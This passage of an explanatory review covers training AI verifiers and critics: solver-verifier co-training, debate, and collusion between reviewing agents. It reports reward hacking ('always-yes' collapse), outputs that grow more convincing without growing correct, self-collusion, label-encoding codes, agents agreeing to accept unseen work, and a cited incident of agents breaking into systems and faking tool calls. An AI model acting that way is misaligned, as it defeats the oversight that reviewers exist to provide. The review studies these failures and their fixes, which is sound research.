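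A smaller experiment tested what happens if one side stops learning. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models had to join the last letters of a list of words, a task in which a program can check every step. The verifier soon stopped improving when the solver was frozen. When the verifier was frozen instead, the solver made no progress for the first 20 updates and ended up less accurate than a solver trained without a verifier. This was a harsh test of freezing the verifier, which had received only brief fine-tuning. A frozen discriminator did help in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, where it had first learned from o4-mini's verdicts.

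### One model in both roles, with tests as the anchor

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare them. For each problem it writes four programs, and known test cases determine which are correct. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The same model, with its current weights, then reads two of the programs side by side and gives each a score, rescaled to a number v between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a correct program and y = 0 for a wrong one, the verifier's reward for each score is

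1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

averaged over the two programs. The cut-off at 0.2 prevents the first of two collapses that Singh and colleagues describe, the "safe bet", in which the verifier scores every program 0.5. Suppose there were no cut-off and the verifier believed that a program was correct with probability p. A score of v would then earn on average

1 − p + v(2p − 1)

Without the cut-off, every score earns the same when p is 1/2, so a verifier that cannot yet tell good programs from bad has no reason to move away from 0.5. If p is anything else, an extreme score earns more than a cautious one. With the cut-off, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while a guess of 0 or 1 still earns half on average, so the verifier has to move away from 0.5 to earn anything. In a version that scored programs one at a time, leaving out the cut-off also ruined the model's ability to write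 programs.

The second collapse is the "empty solution loop". An empty program is certain to fail, so the verifier can score it near 0 and get almost full reward. If training includes pairs of wrong programs, the model can drift towards writing empty or trivially wrong programs that are easy to judge. The solver gets no reward for these programs, but once all four attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero, so the solver's reward no longer counteracts the drift while the verifier's reward keeps updating the shared weights.

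Singh and colleagues trained the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program, so that a model that writes only empty programs has no pairs to judge and earns nothing in either role. At least half of the programs in these pairs are therefore correct, so a verifier that scores every program 1 earns at least half of the maximum reward. This matters less for choosing between two programs, which depends on which scores higher, than for accepting or rejecting a single program.

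With these safeguards, joint training improved the model's programming. Singh and colleagues gave every method eight outputs per problem, so the jointly trained model wrote only four programs per problem, while the comparison model trained only to solve wrote eight. The jointly trained model still had a higher first-attempt success rate, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark and by 8.7 points on CodeContests.

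The evidence that review improved is weaker. When both models chose among 16 of their own programs using the same tournament of pairwise comparisons without elimination, the jointly trained one led by 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench. It already led by almost 3 points without this selection, so better checking may account for very little of the difference. Two other comparisons are more favourable. On the older LiveCodeBench set, the model trained on pairs ended with a correct program on 53.9% of problems, against 47.4% for a model trained to score programs one at a time. A verifier trained on the solver's current programs also did better on all three benchmarks than one trained on programs the original model had written in advance, which agrees with the frozen-solver result in RL Tango.

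### When the model's own verdict is the reward

In both of these systems, a known answer or test decides whether the solver succeeded, but many instructions have no such check. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response has exactly three bullet points and avoids the word "travel". A verifier answers each question, and the reward is based on the share of "yes" answers. In the self-verifying version, the model being trained is also the verifier.

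Shared weights then give the model two ways to raise its reward. Let π(y) be the probability that it writes response y, and r(y) the score that it gives that response as verifier. The average reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all responses, and a small update changes it by

Σ r(y) · (change in π(y)) + Σ π(y) · (change in r(y))

The first sum grows when the model writes more of the responses that already score well, and the second grows when it gives higher scores to the responses it already writes. The second sum is zero if the verifier has separate, fixed weights. If the two roles share weights and both train on the verifier's score, the model can raise its score by answering "yes" more often as verifier.

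Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse". They measured it on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Naive self-verification lowered the model's score from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps, even as the verifier grew more lenient and rewards rose.

Their remedy has the model answer each checklist question several times, which makes the score less noisy. The model also trains as a verifier on "gold" examples with known correct verdicts and on its own recent responses, which it labels by its own votes. With eight votes, a positive label requires at least six "yes" votes and a negative label at most three, and cases with four or five are left out. Finally, a penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that have failed at least one item. Under the rule in their algorithm, this penalty also applies to items that the response did satisfy, which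 may be why a strong penalty worked less well (74.8%) than a weak one (75.6%). Adding the model's own recent responses raised the score to 76.3%, and going from three votes to eight raised it to 77.0%.

The table compares this with verifiers that stayed fixed.

| Verifier | Updated in training? | Training steps | IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0 | 73.9 |
| The model itself, no safeguards | Yes | 400 | 55.1 |
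| The model itself, with safeguards | Yes | 100 | 77.0 |
| Copy of the starting model | No | 200 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 200 | 82.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 200 | 84.0 |
| Program with the exact rules | No | 200 | 87.2 |

Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier prevented the collapse, but the solver did not improve. Updating the verifier with the safeguards in place worked better, although a stronger frozen verifier worked better still. The safeguarded run lasted only 100 steps, so it is unclear whether the gain would last to step 400, where Dash and colleagues measured the collapse. The method needs no separate judge, but it still depends on the gold verdicts.

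### Majority votes in place of labels

Another way to train without an answer key is to sample many answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines why this works at first and then stops working.

As an invented example, suppose the correct answer to a question is 12. In 32 attempts, a model answers "15" ten times and "12" six times, and its other 16 answers are all wrong and all different. The most common answer, 15, becomes the label, so the ten wrong answers that match it earn a reward and the six correct ones don't. The other 16 rightly earn nothing, so half of the 32 rewards are correct even though the label is wrong. Training then makes 15 more common. If the model later answers "15" thirty times and gives two other wrong answers, only two of the 32 rewards are correct, and little disagreement is left to reveal the error.

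Pan and colleagues call this the "consensus trap". In one run of TTRL, an existing majority-vote method, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70%.

CoVerRL adds a verifier that shares the solver's weights and trains with it. For each question, the model writes 32 solutions, then checks up to eight of those that reached the most common answer. It trains on the question only if more than half of these checks judge the solution correct. To train the verifier, CoVerRL treats solutions with the most common answer as correct and a solution with the rarest answer as incorrect. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model is also trained to revise it.

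These labels help even though they come from the same vote that causes the trap. They only have to be right often enough for the verifier to learn what faulty reasoning looks like. It can then reject a popular answer because of how the solutions reached it. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of rewards stayed correct. By the end, the verifier filtered out just under half of the wrong majority answers, up from about 22%, and wrongly discarded around 5% of the correct ones.

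Across four benchmarks, CoVerRL's final answers were 4.7 to 5.9 points more accurate than TTRL's for the three models tested. When Pan and colleagues excluded the verifier role from training, first-attempt accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 69.0% to 64.6%, about the same as TTRL's 65.1%.

The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in judging its own MATH500 answers rose from 54.0% to 86.5% during training, but much of that rise could reflect better solving rather than better verification. The share of its first answers that were correct also rose, from 50.1% to 76.8%, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have appeared to improve by almost 27 points. The mathematics part of RewardBench is a better test because its solutions do not change with the solver. On it, the three models improved by 10 to 11 points each, to between 56.4 and 70.0, which is a real but much smaller gain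 in review.

A verifier can also collapse in the opposite direction to Soft-SVeRL's, by learning to reject nearly everything. In their work on CoVerRL, Pan and colleagues saw this when they combined majority voting with PAG, an earlier method in which a model checks and revises its own answers. Final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. They attribute the collapse to varied wrong solutions outnumbering similar-looking correct ones, and CoVerRL avoids it by using equal numbers of each. CoVerRL also uses a different learning algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing. Reasoning before the verdict also mattered. Without it, the verifier's output shrank within 100 steps to little more than a verdict, and its accuracy suffered, much as happened to RARO's critic.

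### Judging without any anchor

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) removed both labels and votes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. Training then favoured the answers the model had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used the known answers only to audit the result.

After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. If a is the solver's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers accepted and m the share of correct answers rejected, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

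gap = (1 − a) · f − a · m

The gap can never exceed 1 − a, where a is the solver's accuracy, so a judge can overstate an accurate solver's success by less. Accuracy was low here because Zhou had the model answer with its reasoning switched off. In one test with reasoning switched on, accuracy was about 84% and the gap was 8.6 points, compared with more than 70 with reasoning off.

This failure can occur even when the judge stays fixed, unlike always-yes collapse. Zhou does not make clear whether the second-round judge carries the updated weights, but in a separate measurement, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the solver's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. Acceptance of wrong answers also rose among judges from other model families, from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge.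 A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run. When Zhou trained the solver against that panel, the solver learned to fool all three judges, as well as a larger one not used in training.

The remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's. When told only to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Requiring it to commit to an answer first lowered this to 1.2% on the same 128 problems, even though it could see the solver's answer throughout. A judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Zhou used a training reward from a judge that never saw the solver's answer, and that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

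This worked so well partly because the judge was a far better solver than the model it judged. When the judge solved the problems itself, it got 93% right, against about 20% for the solver with its reasoning switched off. A model judging its own work at the limit of its ability has no such advantage. On programming problems, committing first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 37.8 to 22.7 points, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The safer reward also stopped the judge from overstating the solver's progress, but the solver's accuracy stayed about the same.

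### Coders and test writers

Programming offers an anchor that falls between a full answer key and a model's opinion, because a computer can run a program and compare its output with the expected one. The verifier writes unit tests, each with an input and the output that a correct program should give. A useful test separates correct programs from wrong ones, so a test that every program passes is as useless as one that every program fails.

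CURE, the method of *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), builds this into the reward. One model writes several programs and several tests for each problem, and a computer runs every program on every test. If all the correct programs pass a test, the test earns 1 for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails, the test instead loses 1 for each wrong program that passes. With two correct and two wrong programs, the rewards are:

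| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Catches one wrong program | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Catches both wrong programs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Expects a wrong output that one wrong program gives | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expects an output that no program gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CURE uses existing tests to determine which programs are correct. It also bases the programs' reward on those tests, not on the ones the model writes, so writing easy tests does not raise that reward.

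Other methods put the coder and the tester in direct competition. In UTRL, summarised in *RM-RF* (2026), one model learns to write tests that expose bugs in a second model's code, and the second learns to pass them. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also uses two models, and lets the tester read the program it is trying to break. A reference solution supplies the correct output for each test, so only a faulty program can fail.

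The tester's reward in Code-A1 is half for validity (whether its tests run, do not repeat one another and predict the right output) and half for difficulty. If all its tests are valid and the coder has no past failures on the problem, then with p for the share of tests passed

coder's reward = p

tester's reward = 0.5 + 0.5(1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p

A separate tester gets the most reward when p is low, so it looks for bugs. But the two rewards add up to 1 + 0.5p, which is highest when the program passes every test. A single model that received both rewards would therefore maximize its total by writing easy tests for itself, and reading the program would make such tests easier to find. Wang and colleagues call this "self-collusion".

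The sum shows that the incentive to collude exists, but not that training would follow it. Methods like GRPO score each role's outputs separately, so a test becomes more probable only if it does well on the tester's own reward. Collusion would have to develop through the weights the two roles share. Wang and colleagues argue that this is likely, but they did not train a shared-weight model that could read its own programs while testing them. In their shared-weight comparison, the model was given only the problem description when writing tests, which was meant to rule out collusion from the start.

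In one example, reading the code helped the tester find a bug. The task was to find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without repeating a set. The coder's program passed all the supplied tests but could list the same set more than once. After training, the tester wrote lists that trigger this bug, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that the coder has failed and not yet mastered, which has the same purpose as the replay buffer in RARO. When there are any such tests, half of the coder's reward comes from them. Without the Mistake Book, the 1.5-billion-parameter coder's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. The table gives the same average for other sources of tests.

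| Source of tests in training | Weights | Does the tester see the program? | Coder's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests supplied with the problems | – | – | 56.2 |
| The coder itself | Shared | No | 55.9 |
| A second model | Separate | No | 55.0 |
| A second model | Separate | Yes | 57.0 |
| Fixed set by the trained second model | – | – | 56.8 |

Training on the fixed set worked almost as well as live competition. Joint training had evidently produced a useful tester, but once its tests existed, the coder gained little from further changes to the tester. The differences are all small, and they shrink as the models get larger. The 7-billion-parameter coder scored 70.7% with Code-A1, 70.4% with the shared-weight method and 70.4% with the supplied tests.

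### Shared or separate weights

The Code-A1 results do not show that separate weights are better than shared ones. The full method beat the shared-weight version at all three sizes, but when neither tester could see the program, the shared-weight version was ahead by 0.9 points. The full method's advantage therefore came from reading the code. Separate weights help here only if they are needed to make reading the code safe, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Their comparison with CURE does not settle the question either. Code-A1's 3-billion-parameter coder outscored CURE's 7-billion-parameter one by 66.2% to 64.3%, but it started from a model specialised in programming and CURE's did not.

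The other direct comparison is in RARO, where sharing weights had at most a small advantage. Sharing also saves memory and may let practice in one role improve the other. V1's gains in first-attempt accuracy are consistent with such an improvement, although Singh and colleagues did not compare them with the gains from using a separate verifier.

The collapses are more informative than these small differences in accuracy. Verifiers ended up rejecting everything with separate weights in RL Tango and with shared weights in the PAG experiment, probably because correct and incorrect examples were imbalanced. Always-yes collapse, by contrast, requires an update that can raise the solver's reward by changing the verdict. Shared weights make such an update possible when the verdict is the reward. V1 also shares weights, but test cases decide both rewards, so a more lenient verifier doesn't increase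 the solver's reward. Debaters that share weights avoid the problem for a similar reason, as long as the judge is a separate model.

Sharing weights also makes it harder to tell which role has improved, a problem that also arose with the helpful and sneaky roles in checkability training. When verdicts supply the reward, the cautious choice is a separate verifier, or a shared one with enough outside labels to show when it is becoming lenient. A verifier with separate weights can still make the same mistakes as the solver. Zhou's Llama and Gemma judges shared no weights with the solver, yet they accepted more of its wrong answers after training than before.

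## Collusion: when the reviewer gains by accepting

Zhou's Llama and Gemma judges accepted more wrong answers after the solver's training, but got no reward for doing so. In collusion, both sides earn reward from verdicts that ignore the evidence. Two lines of research show that this can happen even when the reviewer's reward depends on being right. In the older one, from 2016, a pair of networks trained to classify texts and explain the result can settle on a private code. In the newer one, from 2026, language-model agents check each other's work over many episodes and come to accept it without looking at it.

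### A classifier that explains itself

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a text classifier into two networks so that people could see which words it relied on, a method called selective rationalisation. The selector, which the paper calls a generator, reads the whole text and picks a few words as the "rationale". The predictor sees only those words and predicts the label, such as whether a beer review is positive. The selector is the executor, and the predictor is the reviewer. Training rewards both networks for a correct prediction and penalises long rationales. Because nobody marks the relevant words in advance, training can check whether the label is correct but not whether the selected words are good evidence for it.

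Because the selector reads the whole text, it can work out the label itself and encode it in its selection. Suppose it picks a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The predictor soon learns which label each mark stands for, and its predictions become as accurate as the selector's own reading, but the rationale explains nothing. Changing either network alone would not improve the predictions. If the selector switched to meaningful words, the predictor would not have learned to use them, and a predictor that relied on meaningful words would receive only punctuation. The verifiers that Anil and colleagues trained with cooperative provers had the same weakness.

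Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, called this failure degeneration and looked for it in the original method. They used short reviews of a beer's appearance and penalised rationales longer than 20% of the words. The selector tended to pick colours. From a review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it took only the words "dark-brown/black color". Yu and colleagues concluded that the networks had divided the colour words into one group for each label. The choice of words alone doesn't prove this, because colours may carry some real information about how a beer looks. But accuracy on new reviews was only 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the whole review, which is what one would expect if the code fitted only the training reviews.

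### An opponent that reads what is left

Their remedy was a third network, an opponent that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector's loss includes the penalty

max(predictor's loss − opponent's loss + h, 0)

which disappears once the opponent's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least h. A selector that picks only punctuation leaves all the informative words to the opponent, so it incurs the penalty.

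Yu and colleagues also built a selector that received a predicted label from a classifier that had read the full text. This made predictions more accurate but also made a code easier to learn. The table gives accuracy on another set of appearance reviews, where a classifier that read everything scored 87.1%. For the methods without an opponent, Yu and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the leftover words afterward.

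| Method | Accuracy from selected words (%) | Accuracy from leftover words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Original, with opponent | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector given a predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, with opponent | 85.3 | 73.6 |

When the selector that received a label had no opponent, the words it left out predicted the sentiment almost as well as the whole review did, so most of the evidence lay outside its rationale. On longer reviews, people had marked 68.4% of this selector's words as relevant when it had no opponent, and 85.7% when it had one. The opponent made almost no difference for the original selector (86.1% and 86.5%).

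A selector can still evade an opponent that reads only the leftover words. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a selector that picks all the informative words and adds a cue, such as the first word of a positive text or the first two words of a negative one. The opponent finds nothing useful in the remaining words, while the predictor reads only the cue. The rationale looks more convincing than punctuation would, although its informative words have no effect on the prediction. Yu and colleagues had proved that a rationale is optimal for the selector if it is short, predicts the label and leaves little information behind, but a rationale with a hidden cue can also meet those conditions. Zheng and colleagues constructed this example by argument and did not show that training produces it.

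### How the two networks lock each other in

Training can also reinforce a poor selection that began by accident. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) illustrates this with a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. The selector and predictor each have a loss of 1 if the selector picks the better sentence and the predictor has learned to read it, and a loss of 2 if both have settled on the worse one. A mismatch gives each a loss of 10 or 20, so both matched pairs are Nash equilibria.

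Let π be the probability that the selector picks the better sentence. The average loss is then

20 − 19π if the predictor has learned the better sentence

2 + 8π if it has learned the worse one

A predictor that keeps adapting achieves the lower of the two losses, which is 2 at π = 0, rises to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, and falls to 1 at π = 1. Training that starts with the worse sentence and moves in small steps would have to raise the loss a lot before lowering it. The paper proves that the loss is concave in general, so a selector can get stuck always making the same poor choice.

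To provoke the problem, the researchers put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, chosen to match the label 80% of the time. When the task was to judge aroma, the original method picked the first sentence in 99.9% of test reviews, although that sentence contained the real reason in only 0.5% of them. Its predictions were still 83.3% accurate, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. To fix this, the researchers added a second predictor that receives every sentence, weighted by the selector's score for it. With this change, the first sentence was picked in only 29.8% of reviews.

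The same paper tested the 2019 opponent on ordinary reviews and found little benefit. Each score measured agreement with the words people had marked, on a scale of 0 to 100. With the opponent, the score went from 72.8 to 68.2 for appearance, from 65.9 to 66.7 for aroma and from 51.0 to 50.3 for palate. The opponent helped more on film reviews, where the score rose from 24.1 to 28.0.

Later work suggests that the problem persists and may be worse in larger models. Plyler and Chi (2025) write in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that these networks sometimes select text that merely correlates with the label instead of the real reason, and they describe such text as a core challenge. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the pretrained model BERT for both roles in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. In 47.7% of test texts, the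 prediction was correct even though the rationale covered at most a fifth of the words people had marked and at least 30% of it was punctuation, articles and similar words.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, use a different kind of opponent, an attacker that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to associate a full stop with "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. Training then teaches the predictor to give each label a probability of 50% for the attacker's words. Compared with the original method, this raised agreement with human-marked words by up to 9 points on beer reviews and up to 13.6 points on hotel reviews. Because the attack tests what the predictor responds to, it could in principle also expose the cue that Zheng and colleagues describe. Ruggeri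 and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, instead train the two networks separately, because they argue that earlier remedies only reduce the locking-in.

### Agents that check each other's work

Language-model agents can reach a similar outcome without any change to their weights. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced earlier the same year. Two agents running on the same model play ten episodes. In each episode, both agents use tools to solve their own task, such as checking a program for bugs. The tools leave a log, typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. The agents exchange messages, then each accepts or rejects the other's work.

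The rule lets an agent accept only if it has received the other agent's complete log. But the log never fits in the five rounds of messages, which are limited to 200 characters each, so only rejection follows the rule. Each verdict that matches the truth earns both agents 10 points. After each episode, they learn whether their verdicts were right and write a private note that stays in their memory. An episode counts as collusive if both accept.

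Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability p. Without the log, a verdict earns on average

10p for accepting

10(1 − p) for rejecting

so accepting pays more whenever p exceeds 1/2. The untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 87% of its tasks, which makes accepting worth 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. The advantage grows as the executor becomes more capable. Accepting is also a reasonable guess about any one piece of work, but an agent that always accepts gives faulty work the same verdict as correct work.

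### Why a penalty for harm is hard to set

One could keep paying for correct verdicts and add a penalty, λ, for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues analyse a version in which a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection earns −1, and a wrong acceptance earns −(1 + λ). Accepting unseen work then earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting it earns 1 − 2p. Rejecting pays more only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

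The penalty must exceed 1 if 60% of the work is correct, about 11 at 87%, 36 at 95% and 196 at 99%. A developer would have to know p, the share of work that is correct, which differs between tasks and changes as the executor trains. A very large penalty also makes the reward depend mostly on a few rare cases, so the training signal becomes noisy.

### Why collusion appears late

In the first episode, the untrained agents follow the rule and reject. In 91% of cases, the feedback then marks the rejection as wrong. After such feedback, the agents relax the rule in 78% of their notes, for example by deciding that a matching answer is enough evidence. An agent that has written such a note accepts without the log in the next episode 72% of the time.

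The effect builds up with repetition, so a test that stopped after one episode would have found no collusion. An agent's chance of giving in for the first time was 30% after one contradicted rejection and 83% after three. By the sixth episode, every untrained agent had accepted at least once without the log, and 98% of rewarded acceptances were followed by another in the next episode.

### Paying for verified evidence

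PROVE replaces the outcome-based reward with one that depends on whether the complete log arrived, which a program checks by comparing texts. Only the reward used to update the weights changes, and the agents still see the game's original points and feedback.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work correct | 1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work faulty | −1 | 1 |
| Log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

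Without the log, rejecting earns 1 more than accepting for any value of p, so there is no penalty to tune. When logs can be sent, rejecting everything is not the best policy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns 1 and a rejection without it earns 0.

The trainer uses GRPO but scores each step separately. A note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, and a message gets the average reward of both verdicts. Each step is compared with the same step in three other runs of the same tasks. With a single score for a whole run, training would make an unsupported acceptance more likely whenever the rest of the run was better than average. Training also has to include later episodes, because all the agents reject in the first one, so it gives no signal about verdicts.

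Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, including some in which the logs could be sent. They then tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes.

| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Log can't be sent: episodes in which both accept | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Log can't be sent: verdicts that accept | 72.5 | 5.5 |
| Log can be sent: verdicts that accept correct work with the full log | 40.5 | 50.5 |
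| Log can be sent: verdicts that accept without the full log | 47.5 | 33.0 |
| Own tasks solved, both versions | 87.0 | 86.5 |

The improvement lasted beyond the six episodes used in training. In episodes seven to ten, training cut collusion from 97.5% of episodes to 2.5%. The improvement also held when the rule was reworded, with collusion over six episodes falling from 51.7% to zero. When a trained agent played with an untrained one, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69.0%. The ten models that Shi and colleagues had tested, including Qwen3.6-27B, colluded in 14% to 85% of episodes on the same sequences, but none had been trained on this game.

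The agents' own work needed a separate reward, because the same weights both solve tasks and review them. PROVE gives each step of an agent's own task a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 otherwise. After four rounds of updates, a version without this reward solved fewer of its tasks than the full method (80.8% against 86.7%) and colluded more (25.0% against 8.3%).

These results show that the agents learned to follow the rule, but not that they review well. When no log can arrive, the rule requires them to reject everything, which is as uninformative as accepting everything. Across both versions of the game, the share of faulty work that the agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%, but most of that rise came from the version without logs. Where logs could be sent, the published percentages imply that the agents accepted 18 of 26 faulty pieces of work before training and 15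 of 28 afterwards. PROVE also needs evidence that a program can check, such as passed tests or a delivered file, and Luo and colleagues note that it does not cover evidence that takes judgement to assess.

### Drift in memory and drift in weights

The untrained agents' weights stay the same across all ten episodes. Only the contents of their memory change, so the drift comes from feedback in context. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what sustains this drift, using a version of the same game with only code-checking tasks. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 pairs of agents once they had accepted each other's work twice, then resumed each pair from that point with one thing changed. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

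| Change | GPT-6-Luna (%) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Each unverified acceptance costs 10 points, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the 10-point charge, accepting earns 10p − 10 on average, which is never more than zero, while rejecting still earns 10(1 − p). The incentive therefore favours rejection at any level of accuracy, yet two of the models hardly changed their behaviour over the four episodes tested. Replacing one agent with a fresh one did not stop collusion either while the reward continued. It returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were fresh. Wiping the memories did work,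 as did letting the complete logs through. With the logs, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

Wiping memory would not help with selective rationalisation, because gradient updates have built the code into the networks' weights. Training language-model agents on the game's own points could likewise build the habit of accepting unseen work into their weights, so that they would do it from the first episode. Luo and colleagues infer this danger from the incentives and did not train a model that way. PROVE instead uses weight updates to make the agents resist what accumulates in memory.

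### Collusion with and without an agreement

Agents can collude without a plan. The selector and the predictor cannot make one, and most of the agents relaxed the rule separately, in their private notes. But some pairs did agree openly. One Gemini agent proposed that they "agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", since the full logs could not be sent. In Cahyono's experiments, nearly all collusion continued after the reward stopped, whether or not it had begun with such an agreement.

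An agreement to work around an impossible rule is far from a coordinated attack. Luo and colleagues contrast their game with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used a package repository as a message board and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of those agents also faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Agents that faked tool calls in PROVE's setting could forge the evidence that earns the reward, so Luo and colleagues recommend signed tool outputs or logs that agents cannot alter.

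Searching the agents' messages for agreements would catch only some of the collusion. Of the 45 pairs that Cahyono saved, 9 had begun to collude with an explicit agreement and 36 without one.

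## Debate training with a fixed judge

Debate training gives the two sides opposite rewards, whereas both agents in PROVE's game gained from the same verdicts. One model defends a piece of work, another (the critic) attacks it, and a judge decides between them. The judge's weights stay fixed, so the reviewing side can adapt only through the critic. The critic may learn to give the judge better reasons for rejecting bad work, but it may also learn to persuade the judge to reject good work.

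### The case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of training for questions that people can't judge unaided. Two models read a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the models improve by playing against copies of themselves. After training, developers can use the models' answers without running the debates.

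The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose two models debate where someone should go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know these facts beforehand, or to hear every argument for both places. If both models always make their best reply, the one line of argument they follow is evidence of how the others would have ended.

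In principle, this lets a weak judge settle questions that it could never work through itself. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. The opponent asks how many of them are below 500,000. Whatever the debater answers, its count for at least one half must be wrong, because the two counts have to add up to 78,500. The opponent names a half with an error, the debater splits it again, and after about 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to add up a few figures and check whether that number is prime. With ideal debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could decide any problem in PSPACE, as the ideal verifier in Hammond and Adam-Day's nip protocol could. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't expect real models to reach that limit.

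They also hoped that both models would tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, and that self-play would come close to an equilibrium and stay there. But they noted that self-play might cycle instead, as GAN training can. The models could become honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to them.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a firmer reason to train by self-play. If the judge accepts a claim with probability p, the side defending it earns a reward of p and its opponent earns 1 − p. On any problem with a suitable protocol, the side arguing for the correct answer can earn the higher expected reward even with limited computing power, whereas the 2018 argument assumed an honest debater that could simulate a deterministic AI system for exponentially many steps. Neither argument guarantees that training will find the honest strategy. A dishonest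 debater may also make an argument whose flaw nobody can locate, a problem that prover-estimator debate addresses.

### What debate asks of its judge

A debate can reduce a hard question to an easy one, but the judge still has to get the easy one right. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater that opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. Irving and colleagues argue that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. They leave open whether people are above that level. They suggest having several judges vote or teaching people to judge better. They also suggest training a model to predict human verdicts so that people don't have to judge every debate.

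Their one experiment used an image classifier as the judge. It learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few random bright pixels, and then stayed fixed. Two players who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one claiming the correct digit and the other a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Making the liar commit to one digit helped the honest player, who won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

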